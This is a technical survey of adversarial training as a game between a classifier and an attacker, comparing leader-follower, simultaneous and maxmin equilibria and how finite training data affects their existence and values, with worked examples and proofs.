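# Simultaneous, leader-follower and maxmin games in adversarial training on finite data

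## The players, the payoff and the order of moves

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) mislabels it. Adversarial training is a common defence in which the developer trains the classifier on altered inputs so that it learns to label them correctly too. Researchers describe this as a game because one side wants a classifier that makes few errors and the other wants alterations that cause many. The result can depend on who moves first. It also depends on the payoff, which developers have to compute from a limited set of training examples because they do not know the distribution of future inputs.

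### Measuring robustness

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a picture that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A human viewer sees no difference, but GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The direction of each step came from the gradient of the classifier's loss $L$, a number that is small when the classifier is confidently right:

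$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the size of this effect with simple arithmetic. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and the weights have average magnitude $m$. If every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. Since $n$ runs into the thousands, changes too small to see in each pixel add up to a large change in the score.

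Let $\theta$ be the classifier's parameters (in a neural network, its weights) and $C_\theta(x)$ the scores it gives to the possible labels of an input $x$. The predicted label $\hat C_\theta(x)$ is the one with the highest score. The hypothesis class is the set of classifiers the learner may choose from, such as all networks of one fixed width and depth. The attack radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance by which the attacker may move an input, and $B(x,\varepsilon)$ is the set of points within that distance of $x$. For images, distance usually means the largest change to any single pixel value. By this measure, $\varepsilon = 0.007$ in the panda example. A small distance is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, leave better notions of similarity to future research.

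Robust loss is the loss at the worst input within the attack radius, averaged over the data. Under a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs $x$ and correct labels $y$, it is

$$R_{\mathcal D}(\theta) = \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)} L\big(C_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

Adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly at every point within the attack radius:

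$$\mathrm{AA}_{\mathcal D}(\theta) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\hat C_\theta(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)\Big].$$

On a finite data set, a plain average replaces the expectation and a plain share replaces the probability.

A classifier that calls a number positive when it exceeds 0.5 correctly labels the negative points 0.1 and 0.45 and the positive points 0.7 and 0.9. With an attack radius of 0.1, an attacker can push 0.45 up to 0.55, so adversarial accuracy is 75%. Raising the threshold to 0.57 brings adversarial accuracy to 100% without changing ordinary accuracy. Robust loss and adversarial accuracy can rank classifiers differently, because one badly misclassified point can dominate an average loss but lowers accuracy no more than any other error.

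### The payoff

The classifier, which stands for whoever trains the model, chooses $\theta$. The attacker chooses an attack $A$, a rule that shifts each labelled input by at most $\varepsilon$. The payoff $\varphi(\theta, A)$ is the average loss after the shifts. The classifier tries to minimize it and the attacker tries to maximize it, so the game is zero-sum.

In *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) write this payoff both for a distribution and for $N$ training points drawn from it.

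| | Population game | Sample game |
|---|---|---|
| Data | the true distribution $\mathcal D$ | training points $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N)$ |
| The attacker chooses | a shift $A(x,y)$ for every input that could occur | $N$ shifts $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N$, one for each training point |
| Payoff $\varphi(\theta,A)$ | $\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\,L\big(C_\theta(x+A(x,y)),y\big)$ | $\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L\big(C_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)$ |

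(In their population game the shift depends on $x$ alone, which comes to the same thing as long as no input carries two different labels.)

The link between payoff and robust loss is short. In the sample game each shift $\delta_i$ appears in one term of the sum only, and the limit on one shift does not affect the others. The attacker can therefore maximise the terms one by one:

$$\max_A \varphi(\theta,A) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(C_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big).$$

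The right-hand side is the classifier's robust loss on the training set, so this is the loss the classifier incurs when the attacker plays its best reply.

Only the sample game can be computed, and using it in place of the game on the true distribution predates deep learning researchers' interest in the subject. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2011) define the costs of a spam filter and of the email senders under the distribution of future email, observe that these costs can't be calculated, and replace them with costs on $n$ training emails. They also warn that the training sample, as transformed by the attacker, is not test data, because the real test inputs arrive after both players have committed to their moves. The same warning applies to images.

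### Three orders of play

In the leader-follower game the classifier commits to $\theta$ first, and the attacker sees $\theta$ and replies. The classifier can foresee the reply, so it solves a min-max problem, and its loss at equilibrium is

$$V_{\text{lead}} = \min_\theta \max_A \varphi(\theta,A).$$

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. A Stackelberg equilibrium is a pair $(\theta^*,A^*)$ in which $A^*$ is a best reply to $\theta^*$ and no other $\theta$ gives the classifier a lower loss after the attacker's best reply.

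The maxmin game turns the order round. The attacker commits to $A$, the classifier replies, and the loss is

$$V_{\text{maxmin}} = \max_A \min_\theta \varphi(\theta,A).$$

Formally this is a Stackelberg game too, with the attacker as leader; the separate name avoids confusion.

In the simultaneous game each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair from which neither player gains by deviating alone:

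$$\varphi(\theta^*,A) \le \varphi(\theta^*,A^*) \le \varphi(\theta,A^*) \quad\text{for all } \theta \text{ and } A.$$

Such a pair may not exist if both players must use pure strategies, meaning that each makes a single fixed choice. Rock-paper-scissors has none, because at least one player could always do better by switching. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over choices. The classifier draws $\theta$ from a distribution $p$, the attacker draws $A$ from a distribution $q$, and the payoff becomes the expectation of $\varphi(\theta,A)$ over both draws. For a defender, this amounts to keeping several networks and picking one at random, where the attacker knows the probabilities but not which network was picked. $V_{\text{sim}}$ is the classifier's loss at a mixed Nash equilibrium. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same payoff, so $V_{\text{sim}}$ is a single number even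 when there are several. $V_{\text{lead}}$ and $V_{\text{maxmin}}$ refer to pure strategies.

Whatever the payoff function, $V_{\text{maxmin}}$ never exceeds $V_{\text{lead}}$. For any $\theta'$ and any $A'$,

$$\min_\theta \varphi(\theta,A') \;\le\; \varphi(\theta',A') \;\le\; \max_A \varphi(\theta',A).$$

The left end does not involve $\theta'$ and the right end does not involve $A'$, so the inequality still holds after maximizing the left end over $A'$ and minimizing the right end over $\theta'$. This gives $V_{\text{maxmin}} \le V_{\text{lead}}$. A player who moves second knows more and cannot be worse off as a result. The argument does not depend on the data, so it holds in both the population game and the sample game.

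If the two values are equal, the order of moves does not matter, and the classifier's min-max choice and the attacker's max-min choice form a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. Classical minimax theorems guarantee equality when the payoff is convex in the classifier's choice and concave in the attacker's, and the sets of choices are suitably well behaved. The loss of a neural network is generally neither convex in the first nor concave in the second. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, conclude that adversarial training is a sequential game in which the order is crucial, and they criticise most earlier work for borrowing its definition of a solution from simultaneous games. *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (2023) takes the same view of most minimax problems in machine learning.

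### What the orders describe in practice

The leader-follower game fits an attacker who has the finished model and can work out the worst shift for each input. Brückner and colleagues consider this assumption usually too pessimistic, since email providers and credit card companies do not publish full descriptions of their defences. An attacker who must guess the model is closer to the simultaneous game. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, had already called it unrealistic to suppose that attackers know a classifier perfectly. Measured robustness depends heavily on what the attacker knows. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against a strong attack with full access to it, and more than 64% against attacks transferred from other networks. Neither figure is an equilibrium value, because the same fixed network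 faced both attacks. The maxmin game describes a classifier trained after the attack is fixed, such as a new spam filter built from spam already in circulation. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, describe an adversary who changes strategy to evade the current classifier and a data miner who then updates it. If the updating continues indefinitely, Brückner and colleagues prefer to model the contest as a repeated simultaneous game, so the choice of game depends partly on how much of the exchange one wants to capture.

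### From spam filters to deep networks

The game view began with *Adversarial Classification*, in which Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) model a game between a spam filter and a spammer who can alter spam, at a cost for each change, but not legitimate mail. The game is not zero-sum, because the filter's payoff includes the cost of measuring a message's features as well as the cost of errors, and the spammer will not change a message so much that it no longer sells the product. They define a Nash equilibrium for this game and state that one always exists in the special case where each alteration either costs one unit or is impossible. They consider equilibria intractable to compute in general, because the number of possible actions is doubly exponential in the number of features.

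They solve a simpler problem than finding the equilibrium they define. They start with a filter trained on unaltered mail, find the spammer's lowest-cost disguise that gets each message past it, and then find the best filter against those disguises. Gao and colleagues describe this work as a simultaneous game, which fits the equilibrium better than the computed moves, because those are made one after the other.

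Brückner and colleagues studied simultaneous play in which the players' costs need not be opposite, and looked for conditions under which there is exactly one Nash equilibrium. They needed uniqueness because players who follow different equilibria can both end up with arbitrarily high costs. Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because one player's strategy from one equilibrium and the other player's strategy from another always form an equilibrium.

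Szegedy and others found that deep networks, too, misclassify slightly altered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a network for handwritten digits on a mixture of clean and altered images, recomputing the alterations as the network changed. Its error rate on images altered by their gradient method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. This contrast is a good reason to model an opponent who optimises rather than random disturbance. Goodfellow and colleagues mentioned that the procedure can be seen as learning to play an adversarial game, but did not work out the order of moves.

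Mądry and colleagues made the order explicit by writing adversarial training as the problem

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(C_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],$$

in which the inner maximisation is an attack on a given network and the outer minimisation is the training of a robust one. This is the leader-follower game in its population form. They trace such formulations, and their finite-sample counterparts, back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The attraction of the formula is the guarantee that comes with it: if the loss is small under every allowed shift, no allowed attack fools the network.

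That guarantee concerns $\mathcal D$, but training uses only $N$ points. Replacing the distribution with $N$ points may change which equilibria exist and how $V_{\text{lead}}$, $V_{\text{sim}}$ and $V_{\text{maxmin}}$ compare. It may also affect comparisons between defences and guarantees of robustness. A network can withstand every allowed attack on its training images and still fail on new ones. Longer training can make this worse, as in robust overfitting, where robust loss on new data rises while robust loss on the training data keeps falling.

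## What a finite training set does to the players' choices

The classifier picks parameters $\theta$ whether the game uses the true distribution or $N$ training points. With the true distribution, the attacker picks a function that assigns a shift to every possible input, but with $N$ training points it only picks a list of $N$ shifts. Existence proofs that are short for lists are difficult for functions and sometimes fail.

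### From a function to a list

Let $B_\varepsilon$ be the ball of shifts no longer than $\varepsilon$. Each of the $N$ shifts comes from this ball, so the set of possible attacks in the sample game is a product of $N$ balls:

$$\underbrace{B_\varepsilon\times B_\varepsilon\times\cdots\times B_\varepsilon}_{N\ \text{times}}.$$

CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, so an attack on the whole training set is a list of 153.6 million numbers between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Such a list is a point in a space with finitely many dimensions, whereas the space of all functions on a continuum of inputs has infinitely many.

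Mixed attacks also become simpler. A mixed attack is a probability distribution over whole lists of shifts, which may be correlated. Each shift appears in only one term of the payoff, so correlations don't affect the average, and $N$ separate distributions, one on each ball, are enough. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) sets up the randomised game this way.

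### Why the sample game has equilibria

Gao and colleagues show that on finite data the leader-follower and maxmin games have equilibria in pure strategies, and that the simultaneous game has one in mixed strategies. They assume that both players' sets of choices are compact and that the payoff is continuous.

In a space with finitely many dimensions, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains its boundary. Each ball $B_\varepsilon$ is compact, and so is a product of finitely many balls. The payoff is continuous because small changes in a standard network's weights or inputs change its scores only slightly, and small changes in the scores change the usual losses only slightly. A continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum and minimum.

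The leader-follower equilibrium then takes two steps. For any fixed $\theta$, the payoff reaches a maximum over the product of balls, so the attacker has a best reply. The loss after that reply,

$$F(\theta)=\max_A\varphi(\theta,A),$$

is itself continuous, because a small change in $\theta$ changes the payoff by a small amount for all attacks at once. So $F$ reaches a minimum over the compact set of parameters. The minimizing $\theta$ and the attacker's best reply to it form the equilibrium. Swapping the roles gives the maxmin equilibrium.

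Without the conditions, a player may have no best choice. If the rules allowed only shifts strictly shorter than $\varepsilon$, the attacker could often gain by moving a little closer to the limit, and would then have no best attack. If the loss jumped, the payoff could approach a value without reaching it. The 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label, does jump, but its average over $N$ points can take only the values $0, 1/N, \dots, 1$, so the two sequential games have pure equilibria even with this loss. An error rate under a continuous distribution is not restricted to a finite set of values.

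The compactness of the classifier's choices needs an assumption of its own. Gao and colleagues require every parameter to lie between $-E$ and $E$ for some number $E$, and they describe this as involving no loss of generality. But the bound does real work. Take a positive training point at 1, a negative one at $-1$, an attack radius of 0.5, and a classifier with a single parameter, which gives the positive label a score of $\theta x/2$ and the negative label $-\theta x/2$. For positive $\theta$, the worst shifts move the points to 0.5 and $-0.5$. With cross-entropy, the most common training loss, the robust loss is

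$$\ln\big(1+e^{-\theta/2}\big),$$

which is 0.0067 at $\theta=10$ and 0.000045 at $\theta=20$. It keeps falling and never reaches zero, so no $\theta$ is best. With the margin loss, which is the highest wrong score minus the right one, the robust loss is $-\theta/2$ and has no lower limit at all. Once $\theta$ has to stay below $E$, the best choice is $\theta=E$. The bound ensures that an equilibrium exists, but here it also determines where the equilibrium lies.

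When the players move simultaneously, pure strategies may not be enough. Consider a single training point at the origin of a plane, with an attack radius of 1 in ordinary straight-line distance. For each angle $\theta$ from 0° to 180°, let $u_\theta$ be the point at that angle on the unit circle, and let classifier $\theta$ have the loss

$$L_\theta(x')=4-\lVert x'-u_\theta\rVert^2.$$

The attacker's best reply to classifier $\theta$ is to move the point to the classifier's weak spot, $u_\theta$, which gives a loss of 4. A classifier with a different weak spot would then have a lower loss, so no pair of pure choices is stable.

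The game has a mixed equilibrium in which the classifier chooses 0° or 180° with equal probability and the attacker leaves the point at the origin. Against this mixture, an input at distance $r$ from the origin produces an average loss of $3-r^2$, so the attacker can't improve on $r=0$. At the origin every classifier has a loss of 3, so the classifier can't improve either.

Glicksberg's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies whenever the sets of choices are compact and the payoff is continuous. The probability distributions over a compact set also form a compact set, if two distributions count as close when they give similar averages for continuous functions (weak convergence). This set is convex, and the expected payoff is linear in each player's distribution, so mixed strategies provide the convexity and concavity that neural networks lack in pure strategies. Bounded parameters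 matter here too, because without them the classifier's distribution could shift its probability to larger and larger weights without limit.

### Why the proof does not carry over to populations

Compactness depends on how one measures distance between attacks. Gao and colleagues use the sup norm, the largest difference between the shifts that two attacks apply to the same input, and under this norm the set of all attack functions is not compact. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and let attack $A_k$ move an input right by $\varepsilon$ if its $k$th binary digit is 0 and left by $\varepsilon$ if the digit is 1. Any two of these attacks move half of all inputs in opposite directions, so they are $2\varepsilon$ apart and no subsequence converges.

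The leader-follower game doesn't need this compactness. The attacker already knows $\theta$ and can find the worst shift for each input separately, and the ball of shifts for each input is compact. Gao and colleagues use this to prove that the population version also has a pure equilibrium. They assume that the worst shifts chosen for each input form a measurable function, so that the expected loss is defined. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove this for a class of losses that includes all continuous ones.

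In the simultaneous and maxmin games, the attacker must choose the whole function without knowing $\theta$. Gao and colleagues nevertheless state, in a brief remark, that the simultaneous game has a mixed equilibrium for a general distribution. They assume that every $\theta$ has exactly one best attack and that the loss has a bounded slope. The best attack then changes continuously with $\theta$, so the best attacks on all the classifiers form a compact set. They presumably intend to apply Glicksberg's theorem with the attacker confined to this set.

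The best reply to a mixture of classifiers may not be a best reply to any single classifier. In the example with the plane, the best replies to single classifiers are the points on the upper half of the unit circle. If the attacker can use only those points, there is an equilibrium in which the classifier mixes 0° and 180° equally, the attacker moves the point to 90°, and the loss is 2. An attacker who could use the whole disc would leave the point at the origin and obtain a loss of 3. So the equilibrium of the restricted game is not an equilibrium of the original game, even though the example satisfies both assumptions.

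The assumption of a single best attack also fails on a region of positive volume in the parameter set, although Gao and colleagues consider it generically true, that is, true for all but exceptional parameters. A network with all weights at zero gives every input the same scores, so every allowed shift is a best attack. The same happens if the biases in the first layer are negative enough to switch off all its units. Networks of this second kind fill the region, so a slight change of parameters would not generally restore a single best attack.

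The remark's conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. If the attacker may shift each input at random, the binary-digit attacks converge to the attack that moves every input left or right with equal probability. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) prove in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that the distributions such an attacker can produce form a convex set that is compact under weak convergence. With bounded parameters and a continuous loss, both players' strategy sets in the population game are then compact, and a mixed equilibrium exists without any assumption about unique best attacks. For the same reason, the maxmin attacker has an optimal attack if random shifts are allowed.

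### Pure equilibria in the population game

Whether the population game also has a pure equilibrium depends on the penalty for attacking and on which classifiers are available. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that no pure equilibrium exists if the attacker is penalized for attacking. The paper assumes two labels, either of which can occur anywhere in the input space, and lets the classifier be the sign of any continuous function. The attack may depend on the label. The payoff is the error rate under attack minus $\lambda$ times the penalty, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The penalty is either the share of inputs the attacker moves or the average distance of the moves.

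Under the first penalty, the attacker takes the positive examples that lie just inside the positive region and moves them across the boundary. The classifier already mislabels any negative examples in that strip, so moving those would incur a penalty and achieve nothing. The strip now contains only negative examples, and the classifier's best reply is to label it negative. This moves the boundary, so the attacker has to choose its moves again. The second penalty leads to the same result, except that the attacker moves points only as far as the boundary.

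This argument depends on the penalty. Suppose the negative and positive classes follow bell curves centred at $-2$ and $2$ with a standard deviation of 1, and the boundary is at 0. An attacker who faces no penalty can move every input by 0.5 towards the other class. This shifts the centres to $-1.5$ and $1.5$, and 0 is still the best boundary. The error rate rises from 2.3% to 6.7%, but neither player can gain by deviating, so this is a pure equilibrium.

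Pinot and colleagues give a similar example and regard such equilibria as pathological, because the attacker moves inputs even where this is pointless. That is a fair criticism of the model as a description of real attackers. However, standard adversarial training doesn't penalize shifts within the attack radius, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Even with a small penalty, an equilibrium of the unpenalized game is still nearly an equilibrium. The classifier can't gain by deviating, and the attacker can gain at most $\lambda$, since neither penalty exceeds 1.

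Pydi and Jog prove that the game without a penalty has a pure equilibrium when inputs are vectors of real numbers. They assume two labels and the 0-1 loss, and let the classifier label any measurable region positive. For each label, the attacker chooses a new distribution of inputs that it can reach without moving any probability further than $\varepsilon$. In more general spaces where any two points have a midpoint, Pydi and Jog prove that the min-max and max-min values are equal, but they do not prove that a best region exists. They therefore guarantee only approximate pure equilibria, in which a player's possible gain from deviating can be made arbitrarily small. The attacker's strategy need not be pure in the strict sense, because the attacker may split the probability at one input between several destinations, which is a random shift in the terms used so far.

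Minimizing the 0-1 loss is computationally intractable, so developers usually train on a surrogate, a loss that is easier to minimize. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) extends the minimax result to surrogates of the form $\phi(f(x))$ for positive inputs and $\phi(-f(x))$ for negative ones. $\phi$ must be non-negative, never increase, and tend to zero as its argument grows. It must also be lower semicontinuous, which is weaker than continuity but still prevents the loss from jumping up at the limit of a converging sequence. The classifier may use any Borel function $f$, which covers practically every function one could write down.

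Under these conditions the order of moves doesn't affect the value, an optimal attack and an optimal $f$ both exist, and each is a best reply to the other. Frank and Niles-Weed allow $f$ to take infinite values, so a score that would otherwise grow forever can reach its limit. The bound $E$ in the work of Gao and colleagues deals with the same difficulty.

Frank and Niles-Weed restate an earlier version of Pydi and Jog's theorem that required both classes to have probability densities, which a finite training set doesn't have. The 2022 version drops this condition, and Frank and Niles-Weed's own result doesn't need it either, so both results cover $N$ training points if the classifier is unrestricted and the attacker may split a point's probability. They can be trivial on a training set, though. If points with different labels are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, some classifier correctly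 labels the whole $\varepsilon$-ball around every training point, so no attack can cause an error.

So these pure equilibria exist because the choice of classifiers is unlimited, not because the full distribution replaces the finite training set. A network with a fixed number of bounded weights restricts that choice. Frank and Niles-Weed hope that large networks come close to the unrestricted optimum, which is plausible, but their theorems don't prove it.

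### Labels and repeated inputs

The sample attacker knows the label, because each shift belongs to a particular training example. The shift in Gao and colleagues' population game depends on the input alone, which can weaken the attack when the same input can carry different labels. Suppose an input at 0 is positive half the time and negative half the time, the classifier answers "positive" above 0.2, and the attack radius is 0.5. An attacker who knows the label leaves the positive examples at 0 and moves the negative ones to 0.5, so the classifier misclassifies every example. An attack that depends only on the input must move both kinds to the same point, so the classifier misclassifies exactly half.

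In this example, the robust loss, which takes a separate maximum for each labelled input, is 1, while the best attack in Gao and colleagues' population game produces a loss of only 0.5. Their claim that the equilibrium classifier solves the adversarial training problem therefore needs the extra assumption that no input appears with two different labels. The problem disappears if the shift may depend on the label, as it does for Pinot and colleagues, Pydi and Jog, and Frank and Niles-Weed. It hardly matters for photographs, since identical images with different labels are rare, but it could matter for a spam filter whose only inputs are a few word counts.

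Repeated inputs can change $V_{\text{maxmin}}$ even when their labels agree. Suppose the classifier can choose between two models, one with loss $\max(0,x')$ and the other with loss $\max(0,-x')$, and the attack radius is 1. If the training set is a single point at 0, then wherever the attacker moves it, one of the models has zero loss, so $V_{\text{maxmin}}=0$. If the training set contains the same point twice, the attacker can move one copy to 1 and the other to $-1$. Both models then have an average loss of 0.5, and $V_{\text{maxmin}}=0.5$.

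All the data sits at 0 in both cases, so its distribution is the same. An attack that is a function of the labelled input has to shift the two copies the same way, so replacing $\mathcal D$ with the training set in the population game does not give the sample game. The leader-follower game is unaffected, because once the attacker knows the model, the same shift is worst for both copies.

The table lists the equilibria for each game and setting. "Bounded networks" share one fixed structure and have bounded parameters. The population attacker may use the label.

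| Game | Setting | Equilibrium | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader-follower | Sample, bounded networks | Pure | Continuous loss (Gao and colleagues) |
| Leader-follower | Population, bounded networks | Pure | Continuous loss (Gao and colleagues); measurable best reply (Pydi and Jog) |
| Maxmin | Sample, bounded networks | Pure | Continuous loss (Gao and colleagues) |
| Maxmin | Population, bounded networks | Optimal attack exists, possibly with random shifts | Continuous loss; compactness from Meunier and colleagues |
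| Simultaneous | Sample, bounded networks | Mixed; a pure one may not exist | Continuous loss (Gao and colleagues) |
| Simultaneous | Population, bounded networks | Mixed | Continuous loss, random shifts; compactness from Meunier and colleagues |
| Simultaneous | Population, attacker pays a penalty | No pure equilibrium | Two labels that can each occur anywhere, 0-1 loss, signs of continuous functions (Pinot and colleagues) |
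| Simultaneous | Sample or population, unrestricted classifiers, 0-1 loss | Pure for real vectors; approximate in other spaces with midpoints | Two labels, no penalty, attacker may split probability (Pydi and Jog) |
| Simultaneous | Sample or population, unrestricted classifiers, surrogate loss | Pure | Two labels, real vectors, no penalty, infinite scores allowed, attacker may split probability (Frank and Niles-Weed) |

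## How the three equilibrium values are ordered, and how sample size changes the gaps

The classifier loses most when it commits first and least when the attacker commits first. The simultaneous game lies in between:

$$V_{\text{lead}}\;\ge\;V_{\text{sim}}\;\ge\;V_{\text{maxmin}}.$$

Gao and colleagues prove this for the sample game. Let $p^*$ and $q^*$ be the players' distributions at a mixed equilibrium, $\theta_1$ the classifier's choice in the leader-follower game, and $A_2$ the attacker's choice in the maxmin game. Then

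$$V_{\text{lead}}=\max_A\varphi(\theta_1,A)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{A\sim q^*}\varphi(\theta_1,A)\;\ge\;V_{\text{sim}},$$

$$V_{\text{maxmin}}=\min_\theta\varphi(\theta,A_2)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\theta\sim p^*}\varphi(\theta,A_2)\;\le\;V_{\text{sim}}.$$

The first inequality in each line holds because an average can't exceed the maximum or fall below the minimum. The second holds because $p^*$ and $q^*$ are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by switching to $\theta_1$ or $A_2$. (In their introduction, Gao and colleagues list the simultaneous game as having the lowest value, but their proposition gives the order above.)

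By the minimax theorem, $V_{\text{sim}}$ is also the classifier's loss when it announces its distribution $p$ first but keeps the draw secret. So $V_{\text{lead}}-V_{\text{sim}}$ is how much the classifier reduces its loss by randomising, and $V_{\text{sim}}-V_{\text{maxmin}}$ is how much the attacker raises that loss by randomising.

Both gaps can be positive. In an example by Gao and colleagues, the classifier picks a row, the attacker picks a column, and the entry is the payoff, with $0<a<1$:

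$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-a\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Whichever row the classifier commits to, the attacker can pick the column with a 0, so $V_{\text{lead}}=0$. If the attacker commits to column 1, the classifier replies with row 2 and gets $-1$. If the attacker commits to column 2, the classifier can get only $-a$, which is better for the attacker, so $V_{\text{maxmin}}=-a$. In the mixed equilibrium, the classifier picks row 1 with probability $1/(1+a)$, the attacker picks column 1 with probability $a/(1+a)$, and $V_{\text{sim}}=-a/(1+a)$. For $a=1/2$, $V_{\text{lead}}=0$, $V_{\text{sim}}=-1/3$ and $V_{\text{maxmin}}=-1/2$.

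### Three classes at the corners of a triangle

The matrix contains no data, so it can't show how the gaps depend on the training set. The next example uses three training points of three different classes, at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. The attack radius is 0.55 in straight-line distance, the classifier can label the plane in any way, and the loss is the 0-1 loss. The values for this example are calculated directly from the definitions and are not quoted from a paper.

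The midpoint of each side is 0.5 from both ends, so the attacker can move any two points to the same place. It can't bring all three together, because the centre of the triangle is 0.577 from each corner.

- **Leader-follower game.** Each pair of balls shares a point, and the classifier must give that point a single label. It can therefore be right throughout at most one ball. Labelling the whole plane with one class achieves this, so $V_{\text{lead}}=2/3$.
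- **Simultaneous game.** The attacker moves each point to one of the two nearest midpoints with equal probability. Each midpoint is then equally likely to carry either of two labels, so every classifier is wrong at least half the time. The classifier can hold the loss to one half by tossing a coin wherever two balls overlap, so $V_{\text{sim}}=1/2$.
- **Maxmin game.** The attacker can move two points to a shared midpoint, where the classifier gets one of them wrong. The third point is somewhere else and the classifier labels it correctly, so $V_{\text{maxmin}}=1/3$.

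The coin tosses need only two classifiers. With the classes numbered 1, 2 and 3, the first classifier labels the overlap between classes 1 and 2 as 1, the overlap between 2 and 3 as 2, and the overlap between 3 and 1 as 3. The second gives each overlap the label of the other class. Either classifier alone has a robust loss of 1, because an attacker who knows it can push every point into an overlap with the wrong label. A defender who judged the two separately would therefore discard both. But the equal mixture has a loss of only 1/2, because when a shift makes one classifier wrong, the other still labels the point correctly.

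Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, analyse the same pattern of conflicts, which García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim found independently. If the corners have probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, a randomised classifier's best accuracy under attack is the largest of $p_1$, $p_2$, $p_3$ and $1/2$. (Dai and colleagues print this expression as a loss, but it is an accuracy.)

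Suppose the training set contains two copies of each point. The attacker can send one copy to each of the two nearest midpoints, so every midpoint has two points with different labels. The classifier gets three of the six points wrong, so $V_{\text{maxmin}}$ rises to 1/2. The other two values stay the same, because the attacker in those games gains nothing from treating copies differently.

With $k$ copies of each point, there are $N=3k$ points in total. The attacker can pair off all of them if $k$ is even and all but one if $k$ is odd. The gap between $V_{\text{sim}}$ and $V_{\text{maxmin}}$ is therefore zero for even $k$ and $1/(2N)$ for odd $k$. The gap between $V_{\text{lead}}$ and $V_{\text{sim}}$ is $1/6$ for every $k$.

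### Why one gap shrinks with the sample and the other need not

The attacker chooses a shift for each of the $N$ training points. If it wants half its shifts to go left and half to go right, it can nearly achieve this without randomising, by dividing similar points between the two directions. The classifier cannot do this because it chooses only one $\theta$.

Rademacher complexity makes this precise. It measures how closely the losses of some classifier in the hypothesis class can match random noise. Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_N$ be independent coin flips with values $+1$ and $-1$. Draw each shift $\delta_i$ independently from the attacker's equilibrium distribution for point $i$, which costs the attacker nothing, since correlations between shifts don't affect the payoff. The Rademacher complexity of the losses on the shifted points is

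$$\mathcal R_N=\mathbb E_{\delta,\sigma}\Big[\max_\theta\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i\,L\big(C_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)\Big].$$

$\mathcal R_N$ is large if the class is so rich that, for most sequences of flips, some classifier has high losses exactly where $\sigma_i=1$ and low losses elsewhere. It is close to zero if the class is small, because most sequences then have no such classifier.

The gap satisfies

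$$V_{\text{sim}}-V_{\text{maxmin}}\le 2\mathcal R_N.$$

To prove it, let $A$ be the random list of shifts. Each possible list is a pure attack, so the classifier's best reply to it has a loss of at most $V_{\text{maxmin}}$, and hence $\mathbb E_A[\min_\theta\varphi(\theta,A)]\le V_{\text{maxmin}}$. Since the attacker is playing its equilibrium strategy, $\min_\theta\mathbb E_A\varphi(\theta,A)=V_{\text{sim}}$. Subtracting gives

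$$V_{\text{sim}}-V_{\text{maxmin}}\;\le\;\min_\theta\mathbb E_{A'}\varphi(\theta,A')-\mathbb E_A\min_\theta\varphi(\theta,A)\;\le\;\mathbb E_A\max_\theta\big[\mathbb E_{A'}\varphi(\theta,A')-\varphi(\theta,A)\big],$$

where $A'$ is a second, independent draw of the whole list. Moving the expectation over $A'$ outside the maximum can only increase the right-hand side, which then compares the average losses on two random lists. For each $i$, swapping $\delta_i$ with $\delta_i'$ doesn't change the joint distribution, so multiplying the $i$th difference by a coin flip $\sigma_i$ doesn't change the expectation. This step is called symmetrisation. Splitting the sum into its two halves gives two terms of at most $\mathcal R_N$ each.

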